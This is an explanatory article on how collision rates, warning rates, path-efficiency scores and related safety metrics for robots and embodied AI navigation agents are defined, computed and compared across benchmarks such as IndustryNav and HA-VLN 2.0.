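# Collision Rates, Warning Rates and Other Safety Metrics for Embodied AI Agents

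## What does a safety measure for a moving agent record?

Safety metrics for embodied AI agents measure what an agent hits, how close it comes to hitting something, and how much harm results. An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and moves through a physical or simulated space. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars, and the software agents that researchers send through virtual buildings. Early work on robot navigation mostly measured task completion rather than safety, and evaluators still score many agents that way.

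Suppose a warehouse robot has to drive to a loading bay 20 m away. It takes a corner too tightly and brushes a shelf. Further along, a worker steps out of an aisle, and the robot passes 20 cm away without slowing. It then stops at the bay. This run is a complete success by the most common measure in the field.

Researchers call one such attempt an episode. It lasts from the start position until the agent succeeds, stops or runs out of time, and it is divided into time steps. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes an agent that takes in views of its surroundings and picks a command at each step until it picks "stop". Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent meets the task's goal condition, which usually concerns only where the agent ends up. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark set in simulated warehouses, requires the agent to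 finish within 2 m of the target, a condition that doesn't take the shelf or the worker into account.

### Arriving, and arriving by a short route

Much of today's scoring comes from a working group's recommendations in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The agent must signal DONE, and the evaluator checks its position at that moment, so an agent that only passes through the target area gets no credit. Distance to the goal is measured along the shortest passable route, because an agent separated from the goal by a wall may be close in a straight line but still have far to travel. The paper proposes a default success radius of twice the agent's body width, or 0.4 m for an agent 0.2 m wide.

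Later benchmarks use a larger success radius. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) sets it at 1.5 m, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for tasks where the agent follows spoken or written directions. A success rate therefore means little without its radius. With a radius of 3 m, the agent can also stop well short of the goal, so the test may not cover the tight last stretch beside shelves or people.

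The working group also wanted one number that took efficiency into account. Their answer was success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\min\left(1,\,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. A failed episode contributes 0, and a successful one contributes 1 if the agent took the shortest path and less the longer its path was. The measure is still used unchanged in late 2026.

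SPL can rank a careless run above a careful one. If the warehouse robot takes the shortest route, 20 m, but brushes the shelf and squeezes past the worker, it scores 20/20, or 1. A second robot that keeps well clear of the worker, touches nothing and travels 25 m scores 20/25, or 0.8. Anderson and colleagues did include the number of "infractions", such as touching obstacles, in a list of auxiliary measures that researchers might report alongside SPL.

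In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots that act on images and language, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that SPL wasn't designed as a safety metric, but say that departures from the best path often point to navigation failures with safety implications. That is probably fair in an empty building, but among moving people a detour is often the safe choice. Wang and colleagues go further and list success rate and SPL among the formulas for judging whether navigation is safe, with no measure of contact alongside them. Their survey mostly concerns attacks, such as printed patches that fool a camera. A drop in success does show that such an attack worked, but success rate doesn't show whether a robot hit a shelf on the way to its goal.

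### Event, rule, exposure, average

To record a brush with a shelf or a close pass, an evaluator first chooses whether to count contact, closeness or harm, and then chooses a rule for detecting it. What the rule detects may not match what happened. A simulator can check at every step whether two shapes overlap. On a real floor, the evaluator may have a bump sensor or a colleague watching video. In IndustryNav, Li and colleagues infer contact when a forward move falls short of the commanded distance, so a light brush that barely slows the robot could go unrecorded. To measure closeness, someone also has to set a safety distance. A warning rate, for example, is the share of time steps at which the evaluator finds an obstacle within that distance; the agent itself issues no alarm.

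A count of events is hard to interpret without exposure, the amount of activity during which harm could occur. Evaluators measure exposure in episodes, steps, time or distance. A collision rate is the number of collisions, or of episodes or steps with a collision, divided by exposure. If the warehouse run took 40 steps, its one contact gives a rate of one per episode, one per 40 steps or one per 20 m. These rates do not always change together. If the robot had spent another 360 steps in an empty corner, its collision rate per step would have fallen tenfold even though the worker was no safer.

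The last choice is how to average across runs. IndustryNav computes a ratio for each run and then takes the mean, so a short run counts as much as a long one. If an agent makes contact on five steps of a 10-step run and on none of a 90-step run, the mean of the two ratios is 25%, while the ratio over all 100 steps is 5%. Both methods are valid, but a reader who doesn't know which was used can misjudge the agent by a factor of five.

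A safety measure also depends on which episodes are averaged. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) measures how close a robot comes to people only in successful episodes. The paper reasonably explains that collisions and timeouts are already reported separately and would otherwise dominate the comfort measures. However, this excludes any episode in which the robot fails to arrive, even if it crowded several people, so an agent that fails often is judged for closeness only on its better runs.

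Averages also hide rare dangerous moments. If a robot passes people at 2 m ninety-nine times and at 5 cm once, its average clearance is 1.98 m. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which came out of a symposium on robots that move among people, recommends reporting histograms or other distributional information alongside the mean, especially when safety is at stake.

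### When the obstacles move

A shelf doesn't move, so the robot is to blame for every contact with it, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). Safety around the worker is harder to judge because the worker can move, so distance alone doesn't determine whether the robot was in a dangerous position.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, uses a protective separation distance, the smallest gap from which the robot can still stop before it touches the person. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) calculated this distance for one heavy industrial arm. It was 0.20 m when the arm and the person were both at rest, all of it a fixed margin for human reach and measurement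 error. It rose to 2.97 m when the arm was moving at 2 m/s and the person was walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

The sensor and computer together take 0.4 seconds to detect the person and react, and in that time the arm and the person close 1.44 m. Braking takes about another half second while the person keeps walking, which adds 1.33 m, and the fixed margin makes up the rest. These figures apply only to that arm at full load, but the distance a warehouse robot needs would also depend on speed. A gap of 20 cm may be fine when both parties are at rest, but it leaves no time to react when they approach head on at walking pace.

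*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines an inevitable collision state as one that "will inevitably lead to a collision" within a specific time interval once the robot enters it. A fast robot can be in such a state even with clear floor in front of it. A log of positions alone would not show this, which is one reason to also record time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction.

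A robot's safety score also depends on how people react to it. If a worker in the aisle jumps back, the log shows no contact, even though the robot did nothing to avoid it. Participants in the symposium behind *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* recalled several cases of robots that had a good record around their development team and then ran into visitors. In hindsight, the team had probably learned to keep out of the robot's way without noticing.

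A collision can also happen when somebody backs into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish such cases by what a robot could reasonably guarantee. Under passive safety, the robot never collides while it is moving, so any contact comes from another party running into it while it is stationary. This still lets the robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for instance right in front of a forklift that cannot brake in time. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision. Another variant holds the robot responsible for what is in front of it and to its sides, but not for what hits it from behind.

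Mitsch and colleagues use these definitions to prove properties of control software, not to count events, but each definition suggests a different way to score the same contact. A plain collision count includes a worker backing into a parked robot. A count of at-fault collisions, meaning those that an evaluation's rules attribute to the agent, may exclude it. Under the friendly definition, whether it counts depends on where the robot parked.

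### Replaying the world, or letting it react

Most of the tests behind these numbers run in a simulator, a program that computes where everything moves and what the agent's sensors would pick up, so they don't put workers at risk. The IndustryNav warehouses run on Unity, a game engine, and contain forklifts, ground robots and workers that cross the agent's path or temporarily block it. Anderson and colleagues favoured simulators because different groups can repeat the same experiment, though they also quoted an old robotics joke, "Simulations are doomed to succeed." Both simulations and physical trials can expose faults in the scenarios somebody thought to run, but they cannot prove that no other faults exist.

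Driving research often uses open-loop evaluation, which is easier to run. The evaluator shows the agent a recording of real traffic, asks it to plan a path, and scores that path against the recording. The agent never carries out the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, the agent acts, and its actions change what it meets next. If the warehouse robot turns too early in a closed-loop test, it has to deal with the shelf that is now in front of it. In an open-loop test, the next frame comes from the recording, so the mistake doesn't affect what the agent sees.

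*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ. Open-loop tests examine the agent only in situations that an expert driver got into, which may exclude difficult situations that the agent's own driving would create. They often penalise a path for differing from the recorded one even if it is just as safe, and other road users typically don't react to the agent. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics, on the controller that turns a plan into steering, and on chance.

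The first of these gets worse with time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a "snowball effect", in which a deviation that hardly matters over a four-second test grows into a failure over a route of several minutes. Open-loop replay also cannot detect a planner that would creep along and hold up the road behind it. The recording fixes how far the car gets, so, as *WorkIng* (2026) notes, a trade-off between safety and progress cannot show up.

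Some tests are only partly interactive. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the agent moves and receives new simulated views, but the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks and cannot react. If the agent cuts in front of a replayed car, that car drives into it, where a human driver might have braked. Such a test can therefore count collisions that would not have happened in real traffic. It can also miss collisions that would have happened, because a replayed car cannot respond to the agent by swerving in surprise. The meaning of a collision rate thus depends partly on whether the other traffic was replayed or reactive.

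### The families of measure

Most measures in use fall into five families, based on the event they record. The table applies each family to the warehouse run.

| Family | Event | Typical unit | In the warehouse run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The agent touches an object or a person | Collisions per episode, step or distance | One contact, with the shelf |
| Closeness in distance | Something is inside a set distance | Share of time steps, or smallest gap in metres | A pass at 20 cm |
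| Closeness in time | Contact would follow within seconds at present speed and direction | Seconds | Depends on how fast, and in which direction, robot and worker were moving |
| Severity | A contact does harm, or could | Force, energy, change in speed, or injury | Probably very low for a light brush |
| Crash records | A crash meets a reporting rule | Crashes per distance driven | Most likely nothing |

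The two closeness families record near misses, moments when contact was close in distance or time but did not happen. Near misses should be far more common than contacts, so they yield data sooner, but they don't show how many would have led to harm.

A count of contacts can mislead because it ignores how severe each one is. Bricher and Müller (2025) compare deep-learning methods for keeping people safe around robots, and describe a robot arm that is allowed to touch a person. The system slows the arm as the person comes near so that any contact stays below limits on force and pressure, which vary by body part. A contact count would record each touch as a failure, even though the system is working as designed. Crash records, by contrast, would usually omit minor contacts such as a scraped shelf, because they contain only events serious enough for somebody to report.

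## What counts as a collision, and how does a count become a rate?

Two papers can both report a "collision rate" even though their evaluators detect different things, count the same long contact as different numbers of collisions, and divide the total by different measures of activity.

### Detecting a collision

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests driving software on a track for model cars 22 cm long. A ceiling camera tracks the cars' positions, and a collision is detected when the outlines of two cars overlap. The position estimates are slightly noisy, so cars that pass closely can seem to touch. An overlap therefore counts as a collision only if it lasts three time steps in a row, at 0.1 seconds each. The collision ends after five steps in a row without overlap, so that flickering estimates don't split one long scrape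 into several collisions.

This filter also removes very short real contacts. At their average speed of 0.73 m/s, the cars travel about their own length in 0.3 seconds, so the count could miss a glancing knock.

*HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a time step as a collision if the agent is within 1 m of a person, even if they don't touch. In this benchmark, agents follow written directions through simulated buildings while simulated people walk about, talk or set the table. The paper also gives two other thresholds for personal space, 3 m when the agent hops between fixed viewpoints and overlapping body radii when it moves in small steps. These may describe how the simulator enforces distance rather than how the metric counts collisions, but anyone trying to reproduce the rate must choose among three possible rules.

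*FLUX* (Gong, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.45 m in its crowd tests, taken from the anthropologist Edward Hall's "intimate" zone around a person. The paper calls the number of intrusions into this zone a "collision count" and describes it as a proxy for the risk of physical collision. It defines the distance only as the distance to the pedestrian, so it is unclear whether the 0.45 m is measured between centres or between edges. A robot 40 cm wide and a person 50 cm across the shoulders would be touching if their centres were 0.45 m apart, but there would be a visible gap between them if the distance were measured from their edges.

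These rules would record different collisions for the warehouse robot from the previous section, which brushed a shelf and then passed a worker at 20 cm. An overlap test would record the shelf, if the brush lasted long enough, but not the worker. HA-VLN 2.0 and FLUX would record the worker (assuming the distance is measured edge to edge) but not the shelf, because their rules cover only people. If the robot had passed at 70 cm, only HA-VLN 2.0 would have recorded a collision with the worker.

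*MUSON* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead of a threshold to identify collisions. A model that takes in images and text is given one photograph from a street, shop or similar place and picks one of six actions, such as "move forward left" or "stop". Human evaluators then judge from the photograph whether the action would make a robot hit a person, a wall or another obstacle. An action can count as safe even if it differs from the one that experts chose, which seems right, since there is often more than one safe way past somebody. However, because the photograph is still, evaluators have to imagine where the people are going and how far the robot would travel, and the definition sets no distance or time limit for the collision.

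The measured collision rate also depends on how often the evaluator checks for collisions. Dong and colleagues varied the length of the agent's forward step while checking only at the end of each step. For BEVBert, a published navigation model, the paper's collision rate in unfamiliar buildings was 0.55 with steps of 0.25 m and 0.26 with steps of 1 m. The lower figure did not show that the agent was safe, because an agent that takes long steps can pass straight through a person between two checks. When they divided each 1 m step into four and checked after every quarter, the rate rose to 0.94 and the agent almost never succeeded. Some of that rise is probably a change in behaviour, because the simulator puts an agent back where it was after a collision, and the agent may then try the same blocked move again.

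Gaps in the data have a similar effect. The evaluator in *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship simulator that replays recorded traffic, cannot check a pair of vessels at a step where the recording has no position for one of them.

### One log, several rates

Suppose a robot completes ten episodes of 100 steps and 50 m each. In one episode it presses against a wall for 12 steps in a row. In another it touches a person three separate times, for one step each. The other eight episodes have no contact.

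*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written directions, defines a collision step as a step with contact and a collision event as an unbroken run of such steps. By these definitions, the robot has 15 collision steps and four collision events. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated traffic, counts repeated overlap between the same two vehicles only once. Under that rule, the three touches would count as one event, reducing the total to two. Under the Mobility Lab's three-step filter, only the contact with the wall would count.

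The table uses the same count of four and an assumed step length of half a second, so the robot runs for 500 seconds in all. The last column repeats the calculation for a test that ends an episode at first contact. In this calculation, the wall press begins at step 40 of its episode and the first touch comes at step 60.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | If first contact ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
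| Episodes with any contact | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Steps with contact | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.22% |
| Events per episode | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Events per second | 4 ÷ 500 | 0.008 | 0.0044 |
| Events per 100 m | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Share of navigation time in contact | 7.5 s of 500 s | 1.5% | 0.22% |

The results in the third column are all correct, but they are sensitive to different faults. The wall accounts for 12 of the 15 collision steps but only one of the four events. Fixing only the wall problem would cut the share of steps with contact from 1.5% to 0.3%, but would cut events per 100 m only from 0.8 to 0.6. Fixing only the person problem would cut events per 100 m to 0.2, but would cut the share of steps only to 1.2%.

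*AdaVLN* (Loh, Bednarz and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small two-wheeled robot in buildings with one or two people walking about, and measured the share of navigation time that the robot spent in collision. Over nine episodes, this averaged 64% of navigation time, with 63% spent in collision with walls and furniture and about 1% with people.

The time share mostly measured how long the robot stayed stuck, so the 1% doesn't mean that the robot was careful around people. Loh and colleagues observed that it did little to go around them. A person who bumped into the robot kept walking, which ended the contact, but a robot that drove into a wall usually couldn't get away, because it had no reverse command and sometimes rolled over backwards. The researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its next move, so that a slow computer would not change the results.

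Rates per episode have the opposite weakness, because they don't account for how long each episode lasted. In the FLUX crowd tests, an episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, after 120 seconds, or when it has hardly moved for two seconds. A robot that soon gets stuck spends less time among the pedestrians, so it has fewer chances to crowd them. An older planning method had the lowest collision count, 10, and reached its goal in 41.8% of episodes, while FLUX had a count of 16 and reached its goal in 64.0%. Without the time or distance covered by each count, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better avoidance.

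The unit is also somewhat unclear. Gong and colleagues label their figures as counts per episode, but in the text they describe the improvement over an earlier model as a drop from 21% to 16%. The later figure could therefore mean 16 intrusions per episode or at least one intrusion in 16% of episodes, which are very different levels of performance.

The MUSON rate is closest to a rate per step, since each photograph calls for one decision. The best of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested chose a colliding action for 6.1% of the 2,022 test photographs, and the worst for 33.6%. The 6.1% can't be compared directly with the 20% of episodes in the worked example, because a trip involves many decisions. If each decision carried an independent 6.1% chance of a collision, a trip with ten such decisions would have about a 47% chance of at least one. This only illustrates how much the two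 units can differ, since real decisions are not independent and many are easier than the test photographs.

In tests with several vehicles, the evaluator also has to decide whose activity to count. The Mobility Lab figure is the number of events per 100 m of combined travel by all three cars. Each event involves two cars, so the average car's collision rate per 100 m of its own travel is twice the published figure. One of the rates in ReactSim-Bench is divided by object-steps, one for each road user at each step. Adding distant vehicles that never collide would lower that rate even if the others drove no better.

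### When the first contact ends the episode

Many tests stop at the first collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as standard practice for robots that learn to navigate by trial and error, where a collision resets the simulation and the attempt counts as a complete failure. They question the practice for training but keep it for evaluation, arguing that a collision in real use is a failure anyway. That is hard to dispute when a robot knocks somebody over, but less obvious when it brushes a chair.

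As the worked example shows, the rule leaves the share of episodes with contact unchanged at 20%, because that metric already counted an episode with one contact the same as an episode with thirty. The share of steps with contact falls from 1.5% to 0.22%, because it no longer includes the remaining 11 steps against the wall or the second and third touches. Events per episode can no longer exceed one, so here they equal the share of episodes with contact. Events per 100 m fall less sharply, since the rule removes distance as well as events. This rate now reflects how far the robot gets before its first contact.

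The two episodes also end before the robot completes the route. If the tightest doorway is near the goal, a robot that usually hits something early will rarely be tested on it.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of how many collisions can follow the first. In their training runs, the robot continued in the same scene until it reached a set limit on collisions. Collisions made up 0.44% of training steps with a limit of two, and 9.81% with a limit of 50. Most of the extra collisions came from stuck robots. At the higher limit, a filter discarded 94% of collisions as near-repeats in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees. The limit also affected what the robots learned, so counting alone doesn't explain the increase. Still, the result suggests that a rate per step can depend heavily on whether the test lets a stuck robot continue.

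### Averaging ratios or dividing totals

IndustryNav calculates a ratio for each run and averages the ratios instead of dividing totals. In the worked example, the two episodes with contact have ratios of 12% and 3% and the other eight have zero, so the average over ten is 1.5%. Dividing totals gives the same result, 15 steps out of 1,000, because every episode has 100 steps.

Averaging the episodes' ratios and dividing the totals give different rates when contact ends the episode. Of the ten episodes, one now has one collision step in 40 (2.5%), another has one in 60 (1.67%), and the other eight have none, so the average is 0.42%. Dividing the totals gives two in 900, or 0.22%. The average is nearly twice as high because contact shortens the episodes with collisions, and averaging gives each step in a short episode more weight. An evaluator who combines early stopping with averaged ratios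 will therefore tend to get a higher rate than one who divides totals.

The choice matters less when runs are similar in length. Every Mobility Lab run lasts 18 seconds, and the three cars on the physical track together cover about 39 m per run. Beerwerth and colleagues compute a rate for each run and then average over 27 runs. One collision in such a run is about 2.5 events per 100 m, so the rates for individual runs jump between zero and fairly large values. On the physical track, the mean was 4.49 events per 100 m, while the mean of the middle half of the runs was 2.45, which suggests that a few bad runs accounted for much of the total. Reporting both figures helps because the mean alone could suggest that every run went about equally badly.

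### How HA-VLN 2.0 adjusts its rates

Dong and colleagues report two collision measures, and both subtract some encounters before averaging:

$$TCR = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(c_i - |A_i|\right)$$

$$CR = \frac{1}{\beta L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min\left(c_i - |A_i|,\,1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of episodes, $c_i$ is the number of steps in episode $i$ with a collision, and $|A_i|$ is the number of human activities the agent would encounter on the reference path, the route the benchmark treats as correct. The symbol $\beta$ stands for the share of instructions affected by people, TCR for total collision rate, and CR for collision rate.

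The subtraction comes from an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that version, the agent jumps between fixed points in a building. A point on the route is "critical" if it shares no reachable neighbour with the next point, so the agent cannot detour through a third point. If somebody is standing at a critical point, any agent that follows the directions will come within 1 m of them, so the encounter doesn't measure how well the agent avoids people. Excluding these encounters lowers both collision measures and raises the success rate, as the paper notes.

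This is a sensible aim, but I-cannot-avoid-it is a strong claim about somebody who is moving.

The agent could often wait for the person to walk on, and Li and colleagues list waiting among the responses they want from an agent. The subtraction therefore removes some contacts that waiting would have prevented.

The formulas as printed also have two problems. Their first term counts time steps and their second counts activities, so if one permitted encounter keeps the agent within 1 m of a person for four steps, three collisions remain after the subtraction. The adjusted count can be negative. If the reference path includes one encounter and the agent stays 2 m away from everyone, the count is −1, which offsets a collision in another episode. The evaluation code may handle this case differently.

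Despite its name, total collision rate is an average count per episode, so it can exceed one. In unfamiliar buildings, BEVBert's total collision rate was 4.71 with steps of 0.25 m and 12.60 with steps of 0.10 m, while its collision rate hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.54. An agent with shorter steps takes more of them during the same encounter, so the count of steps near people rises even if the number of episodes with an encounter stays the same.

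Collision rate is closer to the share of episodes with contact, but dividing by $\beta$ raises it. If four in ten instructions involve people and the agent has excess collisions in two episodes out of ten, the collision rate is 2 ÷ (0.4 × 10), or 50%, although only 20% of episodes had excess collisions. Dong and colleagues report that human movement crosses 35.5% of the benchmark's paths. If $\beta$ is about that large, BEVBert's 0.55 corresponds to excess collisions in roughly 20% of all episodes. Dividing by $\beta$ makes sense because an agent can't collide with people who aren't there, but readers need the value of $\beta$ to recover the share of all episodes.

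In HA-VLN 2.0, an agent succeeds only if it stops close enough to the goal (within 3 m in the version with small steps) and has zero collisions after the subtraction. It can therefore succeed despite a permitted encounter. Taken literally, the formula would also fail the agent that avoided everybody, because its adjusted count is −1.

This makes the success rate stricter than in most benchmarks, where contact doesn't affect it. BEVBert succeeded in 37% of episodes in an older benchmark without people and in 21% in HA-VLN 2.0, after training on each. The rate is lower in HA-VLN 2.0 because people get in the way, the instructions are much longer, and one close pass can turn an arrival into a failure.

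### Which comparisons hold

A comparison between agents is most reliable when the same evaluator tested them on the same episodes, with the same detection and stopping rules. Even then, it ranks them only on the fault that the chosen rate measures.

Comparing one agent across several settings can also be useful. Beerwerth and colleagues ran the same driving software in a basic simulation, in a more detailed simulation of the track, and on the track itself, with matched starting positions. The collision rate rose from 0.37 events per 100 m in the basic simulation to 2.10 in the detailed one and 4.49 on the track. The increase from the detailed simulation to the track is easier to interpret, because the detailed simulation and the real cars used the same controller to follow the planned path, while the basic simulation applied the software's commands directly.

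Comparisons between papers are valid when the papers define the event in the same way and report the totals needed to convert their rates to the same denominator. For example, events per episode can be converted to events per 100 m once the total distance is known. If all steps last equally long, the share of steps with contact equals the share of time in contact. The share of episodes with contact cannot be converted to a number of events, because an episode counts the same whether it had one contact or thirty. Counts of intrusions within 0.45 m also cannot be converted to counts of overlaps between bodies, so the published figures from FLUX, MUSON, AdaVLN and the Mobility Lab cannot be ranked by safety.

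A paper has to state what counts as contact, and with which objects, for its collision rate to be comparable with others. If it uses a distance threshold, it has to give the threshold and say whether the distance is measured between centres or edges. It also has to state how often the evaluator checks for contact, when an event starts and ends, whether contact ends the episode, which encounters the evaluator leaves out, and whether the final figure is an average of ratios or a ratio of totals.

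Publishing the raw totals would make much of this easier. For the robot in the worked example, the totals are ten episodes, 1,000 steps, 500 seconds and 500 m, with one 12-step event against a wall and three one-step events with a person, in two different episodes. Readers can use these totals to calculate every rate in the third column of the table and to see that one of the rates mostly reflects contact with the wall.

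## What is a warning rate, and what does it add?

A warning rate counts the time steps in which an obstacle is inside a set safety distance. A robot that passes a worker at 20 cm can have the same collision rate as one that passes at 2 m, because neither touches anybody, but their warning rates can differ. IndustryNav (Li et al.) reports both rates for the same runs, so readers can check what the warning rate adds.

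### How IndustryNav works

Five experts built the benchmark's 24 warehouses by hand, using real ones as references and varying the aisles, shelving density and obstacle placement. Workers and vehicles follow paths that the designers drew. Each warehouse has four routes, each with a set start and target, for a total of 96 tasks.

Li and colleagues tested eleven general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. At each step, the model received a picture from the agent's point of view, the coordinates of the agent and the target, and a record of its last five steps. It picked one of four commands: move forward by about 1.5 m, turn left or right by about 45 degrees, or stop. In the prompt, Li and colleagues told the model to avoid still and moving obstacles, to keep clear of them, and to stop if no move was safe.

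They also tested three navigation programs as baselines. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses an overhead image of the warehouse, which the language models do not receive by default. It plans a route with 0.6 m of clearance around obstacles and can replan if something keeps blocking the way. DAgger learns to copy A*'s choices, and PPO learns by trial and error in the simulator. The learned policies could complete new routes in the warehouses they had trained in, but this skill did not carry over to new layouts.

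### The two formulas

Li and colleagues call their measures the collision ratio and the warning ratio:

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{F_i} \qquad\qquad WR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{W_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs. In run $i$, $C_i$ is the number of collisions, $F_i$ the number of forward steps, $W_i$ the number of warnings, and $T_i$ the number of steps of any kind. The collision rate therefore covers forward steps only, while the warning rate covers turns and stops as well.

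A forward step counts as a collision if the agent moves less than 95% of the commanded distance. For a 1.5 m command, the cutoff is 1.425 m, so the step counts as a collision if a pallet stops the agent after 1 m but not if it stops the agent after 1.45 m.

To detect warnings, the evaluator uses a depth image, in which each pixel stores the distance to the surface visible there. It checks only the region in front of the agent, a trapezoid that starts slightly above the middle of the image, widens towards the bottom, and covers a little under a third of the frame. A frame counts as a warning if at least 0.5% of the valid pixels in this region lie within the commanded distance plus 0.4 m.

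The pictures measure 320 by 240 pixels, so the region holds about 22,000 pixels. About 110 close pixels, a patch of roughly 10 by 11, are enough to trigger a warning. With a typical lens, an object about the size of a hand would fill that patch at a distance of 1.9 m. Stray readings therefore don't trigger a warning, but a person easily would.

Suppose the agent receives a command to move forward 1.5 m while a worker is 1.7 m ahead. The limit is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 m, so the frame counts as a warning. If the worker stands still, the agent ends its step 20 cm away and the collision rate does not change. The frame would still count as a warning if the worker were walking towards the agent or away from it, because the rule uses only the distance at that moment.

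These definitions come from Li and colleagues' 2026 revision. The November 2025 version used the same formulas but different rules for detecting events. The warning limit was a fixed 1 m, so the worker at 1.7 m would not have triggered a warning. A single pixel inside the limit was enough to trigger one, and a model estimated the distances from an ordinary picture, so one bad estimate could produce a false warning. For collisions, the evaluator checked whether the agent's position had changed as expected after a forward command, with no stated cutoff.

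The 2025 version also had only 12 warehouses and measured success on a map instead of in metres. GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model that appears in both versions, succeeded in 54% of its runs in 2025 and in 11 of 93 recorded runs (12%) after the revision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a warning rate of 37% in 2025, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash has a rate of 14% in the revised version. Some of that drop may be real progress, but it is impossible to say how much because the definitions changed.

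### What the warnings reveal

The table gives results from the revised version for A* and three of the language models, all with moving obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model, and GLM-5.3-Flash comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Agent | Success rate | Collision rate | Warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 100% | 5.55% | 10.04% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.38% | 4.85% | 13.62% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.67% | 10.54% | 18.96% |
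| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.83% | 3.79% | 12.15% |

The best evidence that the warning rate is useful comes from running A* in the same warehouses with and without moving obstacles. A* reached every goal in both cases, but its warning rate rose from 0.3% without moving obstacles to 10.0% with moving workers and vehicles. The success rate alone would not have shown that the moving obstacles made a difference.

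The 0.3% figure is plausible because A* routes keep 0.6 m away from shelves and the warning rule adds a margin of only 0.4 m to each step, so a shelf should rarely fall inside the limit. Almost all of the 10.0% therefore presumably comes from things that moved. The language models' warnings are harder to interpret, because a model that steers straight at a shelf also triggers them, and the published averages do not separate warnings about shelves from warnings about people.

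The two safety measures also rank the agents differently. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest collision rate, and A* has the lowest warning rate. A* collides on a slightly larger share of its forward steps than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but less often has something close in front of it. That could mean A* mostly travels through open space and collides when somebody crosses its path, whereas Gemini spends more time near obstacles of all kinds.

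I would not build much on a gap of 0.7 percentage points, though.

On one route, Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, kept pushing along a rack until 95% of its forward steps counted as collisions. One such run adds about one percentage point to an average over 96 runs, which is more than the gap between Gemini and A*. Li and colleagues also caution that agents on the same route don't necessarily meet the same moving obstacles. A slower agent may reach a crossing after the forklift has gone.

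### When warnings repeat the collisions

Li and colleagues changed what GLM-5.3-Flash received at each step and measured all three rates again. "Memory" in the table means the record of the last five steps.

| Input to GLM-5.3-Flash | Success rate | Collision rate | Warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.55% | 23.23% | 31.37% |
| Camera and memory (the default) | 41.67% | 10.54% | 18.96% |
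| Overhead map | 45.55% | 56.74% | 46.75% |
| Camera and overhead map | 19.80% | 44.31% | 39.93% |
| Camera, overhead map and memory | 57.30% | 12.62% | 21.18% |

With only an overhead map, the model arrived slightly more often than with its default inputs, but more than half of its forward steps were collisions. The map showed which way to go but not what was directly in front of the agent. Adding memory to the camera cut the collision rate by more than half, probably because a model with a record of its last few positions can detect that a forward command had no effect and turn instead of trying again. So a good part of the collision rate measures how long an agent stays stuck.

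The warning rate puts these five set-ups in the same order as the collision rate, so it adds nothing to the ranking here. When an agent pushes against a shelf, the shelf is also inside the warning limit, so one blocked step can count as both a collision and a warning. The warning rate is more useful for an agent such as A*, which rarely drives into stationary objects.

This overlap also means that a warning is not the same as a near miss, in which there is no contact. To count near misses, an evaluator would have to keep only the warnings on steps without a collision. This is easy to do from the logs of each run, but can't be done from the averages in the tables.

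In the map-only row, the collision rate is higher than the warning rate. This can happen even if every collision involves a close obstacle, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose an agent takes 20 forward steps and 20 turns, and a rack blocks 10 of the forward steps. The collision rate is 10 of the 20 forward steps, or 50%. If each blocked step also produces a warning and the turns produce none, the warning rate is 10 of all 40 steps, or 25%. Subtracting one published rate from the other would therefore give a meaningless number.

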